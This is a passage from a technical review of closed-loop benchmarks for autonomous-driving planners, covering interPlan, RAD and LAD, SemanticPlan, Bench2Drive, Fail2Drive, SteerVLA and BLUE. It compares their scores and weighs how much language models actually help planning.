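The recordings in nuPlan contain few if any crashed cars, so researchers need other scenarios to test whether a planner can get past two of them. Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built interPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles, pedestrians, extra traffic or a new destination to ordinary nuPlan recordings. As on nuPlan, planners receive labelled object positions instead of camera images.

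### Why searching the recordings failed

It is easier to search existing recordings for scenarios in which a good planner does badly, as Cheng and colleagues did for Test14-hard. Hallgarten and colleagues tried this on Val14 and found 51 scenarios, out of 1,118, in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. They then sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the low score | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The car started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
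| An object suddenly appeared in front of the car | 7 |
| Simulated traffic drove unrealistically, for example through a red light | 8 |
| Basic planner error, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6 |
| Collision while merging | 4 |

The simulation itself had failed in 20 of the 51 scenarios (the top two rows), and the traffic was at fault in eight more. The collisions were also partly artificial, because recorded pedestrians keep walking whatever the tested car does, and IDM-driven cars ignore a vehicle in the next lane even when the two lanes are about to merge. None of the scenarios required the car to change lanes to follow its route.

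Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a different planner in *Mosaic*. The planner caused 16 collisions on Val14, and they judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Five of the ten scenarios began in a collision or just before one, and the other five involved false or unstable detections that nuPlan treats as real objects. Test14-hard probably contains some similar cases.

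### Eight types of scenario

interPlan has 80 scenarios, ten of each type:

| Type | What the car meets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | cones blocking its lane | go round them |
| Accident site | crashed cars blocking its lane | go round them, if necessary through the oncoming lane |
| Jaywalker | a pedestrian who steps out as the car approaches, for example at a bus stop | avoid the pedestrian |
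| Nudge | a parked vehicle with room to squeeze past | shift sideways |
| Overtake | a parked vehicle blocking the lane | pass through the oncoming lane |
| Lane change in low, medium or high traffic (three types) | a destination that requires another lane, with other cars at most 100, 50 or 33 metres apart | reach that lane |

In the lane-change scenarios, some simulated drivers brake as soon as the tested car enters their lane, while assertive ones react only once it has fully merged.

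Hallgarten and colleagues build an accident site from an ordinary street in nuPlan. They keep the tested car's recorded starting state and place cars ahead of it in the positions of a common crash, such as a rear-end collision. The planner receives these cars as stationary, overlapping boxes. The overlap is the only sign of a crash, and it will hardly ever have appeared in planners' training data, because cars in recorded traffic almost never touch.

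PDM-Closed considers only paths within a metre of its lane's centreline. The crashed cars block all of these paths, so it stops. A car that stops can still score well under nuPlan's formula, but interPlan gives zero to any car that never gets past the obstacle. PDM-Closed therefore scores zero at all ten accident sites. A planner that goes round the obstacle is scored on progress, comfort and safe distances as usual, with no penalty for using the oncoming lane.

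Under these rules, a planner that goes round anything stationary would pass, even if it couldn't tell a crash from a queue. interPlan has no matching scenarios in which the cars are stopped at a red light and the planner should wait behind them. Success at an accident site therefore shows that a planner can get round stopped cars, which is useful, but not that it recognised a crash.

### The 2024 results

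Hallgarten and colleagues tested existing planners, none of them trained on interPlan, and two language-model planners of their own. The language models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Planner | Overall | Construction | Accident | Jaywalker | Nudge | Overtake | Lane change, low / medium / high traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61 / 61 / 61 |
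| PDM-Closed | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62 / 62 / 62 |
| DTPP (learned) | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 40 / 36 / 34 |
| GPT-3.5 writing waypoints | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 / 41 / 69 |
| Hybrid with Llama-7B | 53 | 27 | 20 | 48 | 93 | 28 | 81 / 48 / 80 |
| Hybrid with Llama-13B | 48 | 36 | 10 | 48 | 82 | 19 | 71 / 40 / 77 |
| Hybrid with GPT-3.5 | 40 | 52 | 0 | 48 | 25 | 9 | 76 / 34 / 69 |

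No learned planner scored above 25. PDM-Closed scored 42, but this overstates how well it drove. It never reached the goal lane in a lane-change scenario, and it got its 62 points there for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane.

The waypoint planner was adapted from GPT-Driver and fine-tuned on 600 ordinary nuPlan scenarios. It scored 16 with Llama-7B, 17 with Llama-13B and 22 with GPT-3.5. It drove in a straight line and varied only its speed, so with every model it scored zero in all five obstacle and pedestrian scenario types.

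The hybrid planner asks the language model once a second to pick one of five behaviours: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake the obstacle, or stop and wait. Software first removes options that make no sense, such as merging left where there is no left lane. Each remaining option stands for a centreline and a sideways offset, and PDM-Closed finds the best path near it ten times a second.

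With Llama-7B, the hybrid planner beat PDM-Closed by 11 points, equivalent to about nine complete scenarios. It reached the goal lane in 43 per cent of the lane-change scenarios but collided in 13 per cent of them, while PDM-Closed collided in none. It also scored lower than PDM-Closed in medium traffic.

Several details count against general knowledge as the explanation. The smallest model did best and GPT-3.5 did worst, below PDM-Closed alone, although the stronger model had helped in PlanAgent. All three hybrids scored 48 with jaywalkers, the same as PDM-Closed, even though Hallgarten and colleagues had named this case, a pedestrian who may step out at a bus stop, as one that calls for complex reasoning. Plain IDM scored 66 there. PDM-Closed does worse than IDM partly because it looks only two seconds ahead when it compares speeds. In two scenarios, it could no longer stop by the time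 the pedestrian came within that range.

Hallgarten and colleagues also report that the hybrid planner often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting for oncoming traffic, until it was stuck behind the obstacle. Its decisions often contradicted the model's own analysis of the situation. The researchers conclude that the models lack an understanding of traffic, and they recommend fine-tuning.

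As with PlanAgent, there is no comparison with a planner that chooses among the same options by hand-written rules. Two years later, Ghosh and colleagues built something close to such a planner.

### RAD: lane changes without a language model

In March 2026, Ghosh and colleagues presented three planners: the rule-based RAD, the language-model planner LAD, and a combination of the two, RAD-LAD. RAD is PDM-Closed with its main restrictions removed. At every time step it does the following:

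1. Search the map again for a route from the car's current position.
2. Generate candidate paths with IDM along the car's own lane and the neighbouring lanes, including those with oncoming traffic.
3. Add a fixed set of typical human trajectories, such as swerves, taken from nuPlan's training recordings.
4. Score every candidate as PDM-Closed does, with extra credit for ending closer to the destination.
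5. If the way is blocked, reduce the penalties for driving against the traffic and for leaving the drivable area.
6. Follow the candidate with the best score.

RAD takes human trajectories from data but makes every choice with a hand-written formula. At an accident site, it would relax the two penalties because its own lane is blocked, without needing to recognize the obstruction as a crash. A path through the next lane would then score best because it ends nearer the destination.

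RAD scores 72 on interPlan, 30 points more than PDM-Closed, a gap equivalent to 24 complete scenarios. Ghosh and colleagues tested some of the changes on separate interPlan scenarios. A version without credit for approaching the destination or relaxed rules scored 84.3. Adding the credit raised the score to 90.2, and then relaxing the rules raised it to 93.0. They give no score for PDM-Closed on those scenarios, so the contribution of lane changes and repeated route searches on interPlan is unknown, though probably large.

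On ordinary driving, RAD performs about as well as PDM-Closed. RAD scores 92.31 on Val14 in reactive traffic, and Ghosh and colleagues list PDM-Closed at 92.12 in one comparison and 93.20 in another.

### LAD: what language adds

LAD is built on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model by current standards. An encoder taken from PlanTF turns the map and the objects into vectors, and small networks convert these into the format the language model uses for words. When the model reaches a planning marker, its internal state determines which trajectory it picks from a fixed set. The model can write a short text before the marker or go straight to the plan.

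The text is a template with two blanks, one for the type of scenario and one for the manoeuvre. A completed sentence might be "The car is crossing an intersection and turning left." It can label a scene, but it has no place to compare options or explain why a stopped car will not move.

Ghosh and colleagues trained LAD on two kinds of text besides the recorded driving. DrivingQA consists of 1.2 million questions and answers about traffic scenes, which a larger language model wrote from behaviour labels. PlanningQA describes what the car is doing at the moment of each recorded trajectory. They started from PlanTF and added one component at a time, testing each version on Test14-hard in reactive traffic:

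| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 61.61 | – |
| With up to 128 moving objects instead of 32 | 59.73 | −1.88 |
| With static objects, such as cones and barriers | 68.49 | +8.76 |
| With the plan marker | 68.90 | +0.41 |
| With the language model and DrivingQA | 69.75 | +0.85 |
| With PlanningQA (complete LAD) | 70.77 | +1.02 |

Together, the language model and both kinds of text add 1.87 points, equivalent to about five scenarios. Telling the planner where the cones and barriers are adds more than four times as much. Changing the software that turns LAD's trajectory into steering and braking adds 4.07 points to LAD's score, which is also more than language adds, though this was measured on a different test, Val14.

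LAD scores 40 on interPlan and PlanTF scores 32, but the components have no separate scores there. Some of the eight-point difference may be unrelated to language, because interPlan's construction zones consist of cones and the original PlanTF does not receive static objects as input.

LAD solves the speed problem. On one graphics processor, it produces a plan in 43 milliseconds without text, 102 with up to ten tokens of text and 222 with up to forty. PlanAgent needed several seconds per call. Diffusion Planner, which has no language model, takes 50 milliseconds on the same hardware. But LAD is this fast because its model is tiny and its text very short, so these times don't show that a model with far more knowledge could run as fast.

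Ghosh and colleagues write that reasoning text improves planning, but their component tests vary the text used in training and do not compare the same trained model with and without text while it drives. They also cut the text off at random points during training and saw no drop in performance.

RAD-LAD adds LAD's trajectory and shifted copies of it to RAD's candidates, and a rule-based scorer chooses among them. RAD-LAD scores 74 on interPlan, compared with 72 for RAD. The difference is equivalent to less than two of the 80 scenarios, which is too few to rule out chance without further testing. The score also rises from 80.53 to 81.36 on Test14-hard and from 92.31 to 92.35 on Val14.

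### Other planners on interPlan

Ghosh and colleagues leave several strong planners out of their comparison, including the 2024 hybrid. Among the planners below, most of those that beat PDM-Closed use no language model:

| Planner | Language model | interPlan | Accident sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | no | 25 | 0 |
| ExecDiffuser | no | 38 | – |
| LAD | yes | 40 | – |
| PDM-Closed | no | 42 | 0 |
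| AWM-Planner | no | 46 | – |
| Hybrid with Llama-7B | yes | 53 | 20 |
| Mosaic | no | 54 | 30 |
| Diffusion-ES | no | 57 | 51 |
| SAH-Drive | no | 64 | 44 |
| RAD | no | 72 | – |
| RAD-LAD | yes | 74 | – |

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines PDM-Closed with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into possible trajectories. Fan and colleagues trained the network only on nuPlan's small "mini" dataset. The system rates the paths from both sources and switches to the network when PDM-Closed does badly, for instance when the car is stuck. It scores 72 in construction zones and 78 when overtaking, compared with 27 and 28 for the 2024 hybrid. Fan and colleagues suggest that training a dedicated driving model may work better than adding a language model to a conventional planner. They base this on a comparison with the 2024 hybrid, which used old language models.

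Mosaic runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive*, a learned planner with hand-written path selection, and at each step follows whichever path scores better. The two planners score 43 and 44 separately and 54 together. At accident sites each scores zero alone, but Le Large and colleagues report 29.8 for the combination. Adding a second planner can therefore greatly improve scores even when neither planner uses language, so the two points that LAD adds to RAD may not depend on language. Nobody has reported what RAD would gain from a learned planner that had never been trained on text.

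The latest results, from October 2026, also come from planners without a language model. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports 38.35, compared with 24.71 for Diffusion Planner. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.25 for a diffusion planner refined with reinforcement learning.

That last figure does not belong in the table, because researchers use at least two versions of interPlan. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both. PDM-Closed scores 69.64 on the full version and 41.81 on InterPlan10, which seems to be the original set of 80 scenarios. PlanTF scores 47.72 on the full version and 33.00 on InterPlan10. Yang and colleagues give PlanTF 47.70, so they almost certainly used the full version. Comparing their planner's 57 with the familiar 42 would wrongly suggest that it beats PDM-Closed, which scores about 12 points higher than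 their planner on the full version.

Nie and colleagues also report a score of 42.87 on InterPlan10 for PLUTO, a learned planner. That is higher than LAD's 40, although Ghosh and colleagues describe LAD as the best learned planner on interPlan.

### Geometric and semantic difficulty

Ghosh and colleagues distinguish geometric difficulty, which disappears when the planner has a wider choice of paths, from semantic difficulty, which should require language. Their main evidence for this distinction is RAD's scores.

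Scores at the accident sites support the view that much of the difficulty in current benchmarks is geometric. Hallgarten and colleagues designed these scenarios to require an understanding of crashes, but Diffusion-ES and SAH-Drive, which have no such understanding, scored 51 and 44 on them. The best language-model hybrid of 2024 scored 20.

But interPlan had been public since 2024, and RAD's designers knew what it contained. RAD's new abilities closely match interPlan's scenario types, with lane changes for the lane-change scenarios and relaxed rules for blocked lanes. The designers also checked some of their changes on other interPlan scenarios. RAD's score of 72 may therefore partly reflect overfitting to a known list of situations.

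Ghosh and colleagues reply that lane changes and repeated route searches are general driving abilities, and that RAD does not get worse on ordinary roads. This fairly answers the charge that they tuned RAD to a few odd cases at the expense of normal driving, but it does not show how RAD would perform in new kinds of rare situation. That would require testing it on scenarios its designers had never seen.

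*RAD-LAD*'s comparison with human driving is weaker. The paper argues that RAD halves the gap between PDM-Closed and human performance on Test14-hard, using a human score of 85.96. But that score comes from non-reactive traffic, while the two planners' scores come from reactive traffic, where Nie and colleagues report a score of only 68.80 for the human's recorded path. The simulated traffic may also favour rule-based planners, since learned planners improved in the more lifelike traffic of *nuPlan-R*.

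The benchmark could also understate how much language models can help. If few interPlan scenarios depend on understanding what people or objects in the scene mean, a language model has little opportunity to help, and a two-point gain is weak evidence of its value elsewhere. For example, nuPlan's object list represents a police officer waving cars through a red light as just a pedestrian. LAD is also a weak test of what current models could contribute, because it uses a very small model and template sentences.

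Ghosh and colleagues take LAD's larger gain on interPlan than on Test14-hard as a sign that language helps most in semantically complex scenarios. But they give no scores by scenario type, so the gain on interPlan could have come from any of the eight types. They also did not label scenarios as geometric or semantic before the test, so the distinction risks becoming circular, with "semantic" meaning whatever RAD fails to solve. In a better test, researchers would have people label the scenarios in advance, add a language model and a text-free learned planner to RAD separately, and check whether the language model's advantage is concentrated in the semantic group.

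### Language models as other road users

A benchmark with more semantic difficulty needs road users who do more than follow a lane or walk along a recorded path. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to control them. Each simulated person has a written role, such as a passenger running for a bus. Every two seconds, the model, Qwen3.6-27B, receives a description and a picture of the person's surroundings and chooses a direction, a speed and sometimes an action, such as getting into a car or waving. A separate network turns the choice into realistic walking. Simulated drivers choose manoeuvres, which conventional software carries out.

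The SemanticPlan benchmark has more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types, set on real nuPlan streets. One part tests whether planners avoid collisions. Its simulated people repeat movements generated in advance, so every planner faces the same ones. PDM-Hybrid, which won the nuPlan challenge, scores highest at 0.651 out of 1, followed by PDM-Closed at 0.644. Diffusion Planner scores 0.373.

The other part tests decisions that depend on meaning, such as whether to obey a traffic officer or whether to sound the horn. The simulated people respond to the car here. Gu and colleagues compared three planners:

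| Planner | Progress in general scenarios | Penalty in general scenarios | Progress where honking is needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.580 | 0.574 | 0.499 | 0.353 |
| IDM with a language model | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.389 |
| The same, with the option to stop | 0.395 | 0.146 | 0.335 | 0.309 |

The language model raises the overall score by 0.036, a small gain even though the benchmark is designed to test understanding of meaning. Part of the gain again comes from an ability that the baseline lacks. The clearest improvement is in scenarios where the car must honk to get through, and plain IDM cannot honk. When the model can also order a stop, the car breaks far fewer of the scenario's rules but makes so little progress that it scores below plain IDM.

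The set-up also helps the language model by giving the planner a short text about what each nearby person is doing, such as "waving to stop a car", so it does not have to interpret the gesture itself. Qwen3.6-27B both plays the road users and advises the planner, so the two may share assumptions about how people behave in traffic, much as IDM planners do with IDM traffic. This could also help the planner.

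Gu and colleagues checked ten scenario types and found that the simulated people did what their role required in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent when a much smaller model controlled them. The simulated people walked at about 2 metres per second on average, twice as fast as the pedestrians in nuPlan's recordings. A full run of the interactive part took 15.1 hours on eight graphics processors, ten times as long as the part with prepared movements.

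Language models can also write the scenarios. The agents in *PlannerForge* (2026) build test cases for motion planners. With a basic prompt, three recent models failed in 11 to 11.5 per cent of attempts. With worked examples or step-by-step instructions in the prompt, they had no failures. This makes scenarios easier to produce, but a scenario that runs without errors may still be unrealistic or too easy.

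Nie and colleagues create difficult traffic without using language, by training a model of ordinary traffic to pick one or two road users in each scene and make them obstruct the tested car. The average score of seven planners on Test14-hard fell from 70.2 to 67.5 in this traffic. Training a planner in this traffic raised its InterPlan10 score from 40.95 to 45.92.

Some rare situations are missing from all these benchmarks. Gu and colleagues began with about 80 ideas and dropped those that were hard to simulate, especially ones that depend on appearance, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. A model that takes camera images might have its greatest advantage in those situations, but tests of a planner that receives only boxes and short descriptions cannot measure it.

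## Tests that change one thing at a time: paired routes in CARLA

CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on a game engine, renders streets, vehicles, pedestrians and weather. It produces simulated lidar data and the camera images that nuPlan lacks, and it runs tests in closed loop. Researchers can also run the same stretch of road twice with a single difference, such as a deer in place of a pedestrian. If a planner brakes for the pedestrian but hits the deer, the substitution probably caused the failure.

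### Bench2Drive and its familiar scenarios

Much of the evidence for driving VLAs in CARLA comes from Bench2Drive. Its 220 routes are each about 150 metres long, with five for each of 44 scenario types such as construction zones, accidents and jaywalkers. The benchmark reports two main numbers. The driving score of a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without an infraction, apart from minor ones such as driving too slowly. *AutoAgent0* (2026) gives a penalty factor of 0.7 for running out of time in a scenario. A car that finishes its route with that one infraction therefore has a driving score of 70, but the route counts as a failure.

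A planner can get a higher driving score for making the more dangerous of two choices. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a CARLA test in which researchers narrowed the gap between two vehicles step by step. In one pair of runs with the gap fully closed, a planner that stopped scored 39.1, while another that touched the vehicles as it pushed past them scored 54.5.

A bigger problem for judging how planners handle rare situations is that they usually train on the same scenario types they are tested on. An expert program with access to the simulator's exact data drives through these scenarios, and the planner learns to imitate it. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) calls Bench2Drive more of a "training" benchmark because planners also see its towns during training.

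A planner's score may depend less on whether it has trained in the test towns than on whether it has trained on the same types of scenario. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed two towns from a camera-based planner's training data and tested it only in those towns. Its driving score was 61.2, compared with 61.0 when it had trained on all towns, but its training data still included the same scenario types. In another experiment, they replaced the current camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The planner still succeeded on 21 of the 220 routes, including all five in which a car merges from a motorway slip road, because it always slowed down at the merge.

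Some training methods make training even more similar to the test. Fu et al. (2025), in *MindDrive*, trained a driving VLA by reinforcement learning on 44 routes and checked that the mix of skills resembled Bench2Drive's. This is a sensible way to improve a planner, but it makes the benchmark a weaker test of how the planner handles new situations.

### How Fail2Drive works

In April 2026, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, introduced a benchmark of 100 route pairs for this purpose. Each pair has a base route, which uses standard CARLA material, and a shifted route in the same place with the same traffic and one deliberate change. The routes average 219 metres. The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes, in four groups:

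| Kind of shift | What the car meets | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (5 classes) | roadworks outside its lane, a crowd on the pavement, an object it can pass without swerving, a picture of a child on a bus stop | drive on normally |
| Appearance, braking (5 classes) | an animal instead of a pedestrian, a partly covered stop sign, a car that brakes without brake lights | slow down or stop |
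| Appearance, steering (3 classes) | a car parked at an odd angle, roadworks without the usual signs or cones, an unfamiliar obstacle | go round it |
| Behaviour (4 classes) | people walking along the lane, a pedestrian crossing beside roadworks, a completely blocked road, a wall across the road | follow slowly, or stop and wait |

The rules forbid training on these scenarios or their new objects. They allow pretraining on internet text and images, so a language model may use what it learned there about deer and hay bales. This makes Fail2Drive a fair test of whether general knowledge carries over to new situations.

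The benchmark's combined score is the harmonic mean of the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR):

combined score = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

The relative drop compares the two halves of the benchmark:

relative drop = (base score − shifted score) / base score × 100

SimLingo, a driving VLA with one front camera and a small language model, has a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3 per cent on the base routes. On the shifted routes, its driving score is 71.7 and its success rate is 55.0 per cent. Its combined score falls from 80.9 to 62.2, a relative drop of (80.9 − 62.2) / 80.9, or 23.1 per cent.

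### Scores before and after the shift

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned systems, each with three random seeds, and one rule-based expert:

| Planner | Language model | Input | Base | Shifted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | yes | one camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| Orion | yes | six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| TransFuser++ | no | camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
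| HiP-AD | no | six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| UniAD | no | six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| TCP | no | one camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | no | exact object data | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D | no (rule-based) | exact object data | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

SimLingo and TransFuser++ perform almost equally on the base routes, but SimLingo's performance drops more on the shifted routes. This doesn't show that the language model hurt performance, because TransFuser++ also has lidar. Their success rates on the shifted routes, 55.0 and 61.1 per cent, differ by about six routes, which is within the margin of error of a 100-route test. The result does rule out a large, general advantage from SimLingo's pretraining in these scenarios.

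Orion's small drop is less impressive than it looks, because when a planner already fails on many base routes, its score has less room to fall. TCP, the weakest planner, also has a small drop. In the steering group, Orion's score rose by 47.9 per cent when the obstacles became unfamiliar, but it was still poor at 34.0. For this reason, Gerstenecker and colleagues based their detailed analysis on the four learned planners with base scores above 70.

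The groups differ far more than the planners do. These are the scores on the shifted routes, with the relative change in brackets:

| Planner | Robustness | Braking | Steering | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) |
| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) |
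| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

Planners often brake correctly for unfamiliar things but are much worse at steering around them. The four planners scored between 11 and 23 when the obstacle itself was new, although it was large and plainly visible. They seem to have learned to react to CARLA's usual cones, signs and parked cars rather than to any solid object in the lane. Removing the cones from a construction site but leaving the large warning sign cut PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0, even though the planner receives exact object positions.

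One of these changes favours SimLingo. Removing the main warning sign from a construction site lowered SimLingo's score from 75.7 to 56.1 and TransFuser++'s from 33.2 to 0. SimLingo also has the best shifted score in the steering group. Its pretraining may help it recognise roadworks without the usual sign, but Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest the two models differed because TransFuser++ had overfitted to how a CARLA construction site looks in lidar data.

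General knowledge ought to matter most in the behaviour group, since recognising a pedestrian should be enough to avoid driving into one from behind. Yet SimLingo scored lowest of the four planners there. When a small group of people walked along its lane, its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87 per cent of the runs. Its text often described a car or cyclist ahead that did not exist. The vocabulary of its training data had apparently displaced any general knowledge about pedestrians.

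### Blocked roads and picture walls

In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close the entire road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstruction. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5 per cent. TransFuser++ did best, with a fall of 26.7 per cent, but in one run it detected the vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed. CARLA's standard training scenarios contain only obstacles that the car can get past, so these planners' training data included no examples of an expert waiting in front of one.

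The wall scenario is more extreme. In four of its five versions, the wall carries a life-size photograph of a road. All four planners' scores fell from about 100 to 0. In one run, SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle in it. In another, it detected the wall and tried to change lanes, but this run also ended in a collision.

The photograph of a road on the wall cannot explain every failure, though it makes the hazard unrealistic and could mislead a camera-only planner. TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to a surface whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 does not use images at all. The planners also failed on the fifth version of the wall, which is plain brick. A more ordinary explanation is that they had not learned to stop and wait when there is no way through.

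The pairing is also less exact in this group than in the others. An unfamiliar obstacle is paired with a familiar one, so the drop in score measures the effect of unfamiliarity. But the base route for a blocked road or a wall has no obstacle, so the drop reflects both the novelty of the situation and its difficulty. Planners might have lost some points even if they had trained on it. A better control would be to train a planner on blocked roads and then test it on a new kind of blockage.

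### Why the rule-based expert barely loses points

PDMLite-F2D's small drop, from 96.3 to 94.6, is not evidence that hand-written rules generalise far better than learned planners. The program receives exact object positions from the simulator, so it cannot mistake a photograph for a road. More importantly, Gerstenecker and colleagues built it by extending an existing expert, PDM-Lite, specifically to cover the new scenarios. They use it to check that a new scenario is solvable and to produce demonstrations.

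Exact positions alone are not enough, because PlanT 2.0 has them too and loses 25 per cent. The extra rules probably account for much of the difference. Testing whether rules generalise would require a rule-based planner whose designers had not seen the 17 classes. It is also unclear whether the rules in RAD, another rule-based planner, generalise, because its new abilities matched interPlan's known list of situations.

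### SteerVLA: a large gain in familiar scenarios

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the best result for language in CARLA. It splits the work between two small vision-language models. The first takes the camera image, the route instruction and the car's recent speeds and headings. It writes a description of the relevant road users, then a detailed instruction such as "decelerate rapidly and cautiously make a slight right adjustment". The second takes the image and the detailed instruction, but not the description, and outputs waypoints.

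Both models learned from the recorded drives that SimLingo used. Gao and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refine the instructions by comparing them with how the car moved. They generated the descriptions from the simulator's object labels.

SteerVLA scores 90.71 on Bench2Drive, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo. Gao and colleagues also chose 80 of the 220 routes as a long-tail subset and sorted them into 11 types of their own, some broader than Bench2Drive's. There the lead grows from 4.77 to 8.04 points:

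| Scenario type | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Yielding to an emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| The other seven types, averaged | 50 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| All | 80 | 83.9 | 91.9 |

Three scenario types account for about 98 per cent of the gain. In all three, something blocks the way, much like in interPlan's obstacle scenarios. In the other seven, which include jaywalkers and sudden braking, SimLingo already did so well that there was little room to improve. On the 140 routes outside the subset, the two overall scores imply that SteerVLA leads by about 2.9 points, so its advantage is larger in the chosen scenarios, as its designers expected.

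These scenarios are rare on real roads, but SteerVLA saw similar ones in training. *PersonaDrive* (2026), which uses the same collection of 3.1 million training samples, describes the collection's routes as covering the CARLA Leaderboard's scenario types, and Bench2Drive draws on those types. The result shows that SteerVLA learned these manoeuvres better than SimLingo did from the same drives. It is little evidence of how SteerVLA would handle something outside its training, and Gao and colleagues report that it often cannot recover after a mistake puts it in an unusual position.

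The ablation gives some idea of where the gain came from:

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| SimLingo | 85.94 |
| Two models, SimLingo's original instructions | 88.81 |
| Two models, refined instructions and written descriptions | 90.71 |

The first step adds 2.87 points, but it also introduces a second model and a history of the car's motion, a known source of shortcuts. The second step adds 1.90 points, but it changes the instructions and introduces the descriptions at the same time, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed. Language labels that match the car's movements may simply be good training data.

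SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds per decision and makes 20 decisions per simulated second, so its score depends on the simulator pausing during each decision. *SWIFT*'s experiments with delayed commands suggest that SteerVLA would do far worse if the simulation kept running.

### BLUE: when written text helps

A more direct test is to take one trained model and switch its text on and off. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *BLUE* with SimLingo, which can output waypoints with or without first writing a sentence about the scene. They ran every Bench2Drive route several times in both modes. Text clearly improved driving on 14.5 per cent of the routes, made it worse on 23.6 per cent, and had no clear effect on the remaining 61.8 per cent. Text also made driving worse on more routes than it improved when they shortened the text, switched it to Chinese, or used a different driving VLA, CriticVLA.

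Their method, BLUE, tries to keep the text where it helps:

1. Drive about 400 training routes repeatedly in both modes.
2. Mark the routes on which text raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and find the stretches of those routes where the two modes drive differently.
3. Train a small network, the gate, to predict from SimLingo's internal state whether text will help.
4. While driving, write text only when the gate's output is above a threshold.

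The driving model itself does not change. These are the success rates on Bench2Drive under different rules for when to write:

| When SimLingo writes text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Always | 66.9% |
| Never | 69.6% |
| On half of all frames, at random | 71.0% |
| On the most complex routes | 71.4% |
| When a gate trained on CriticVLA chooses | 71.6% |
| When its own gate chooses | 76.2% |
| In the better mode for each route, picked afterwards | 78.4% |

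Ling and colleagues give evidence that text can improve driving. Their gate turns text on for 21 per cent of frames, which improves results by 6.6 percentage points over never using it. Comparisons with random and complexity-based rules show that the gain does not come only from writing less often.

In the same table, route complexity does not predict where text is useful, and a gate trained on one model does not work well on another. Both results weaken the usual argument that language helps in difficult scenes. Ling and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the model rather than on the driving scenario. Text may therefore be correcting SimLingo's particular weaknesses, some of which a better planner would not have.

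The model was again familiar with Bench2Drive's scenario types, although the gate's training routes did not overlap with the test routes. Fail2Drive adds shifts that were new to the model. BLUE scores 84.8 on the base routes and 65.6 on the shifted ones, compared with SimLingo's 80.9 and 62.2. The relative drops are nearly the same, at 22.7 per cent for BLUE and 23.1 per cent for SimLingo. Choosing when to write text improved driving in general but did almost nothing to reduce the loss from unfamiliar changes. Running Fail2Drive with the text switched off throughout would show whether text helps more on the shifted routes than on the base ones.

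Several newer planners without a language model do better. BevAD, which uses only cameras, scores 85.3 and 74.9, a drop of 12.2 per cent. Its paper, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), warns that fixed locations and similar behaviour in CARLA's training drives encourage overfitting, and describes a generator for more than 100,000 combinations of route and scenario. More varied training may explain BevAD's smaller drop. BridgeDrive, which also uses lidar, scores 93.3 and 78.3.

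Further training can also help a lot. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses simulated drives to improve a trained planner, with a method related to DAgger. It averages 68.8 across Fail2Drive's four groups, compared with 58.8 for SimLingo. The largest gain, 30.8 points, is in the behaviour group, where SimLingo had been weakest. In the latest results, from November 2026, *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds a system around BridgeDrive and raises its shifted score from 78.3 to 91.4. That is close to the rule-based expert's 94.6, so Fail2Drive may soon be too easy to separate the best systems.

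### Patronus: closed-loop driving without a benchmark score

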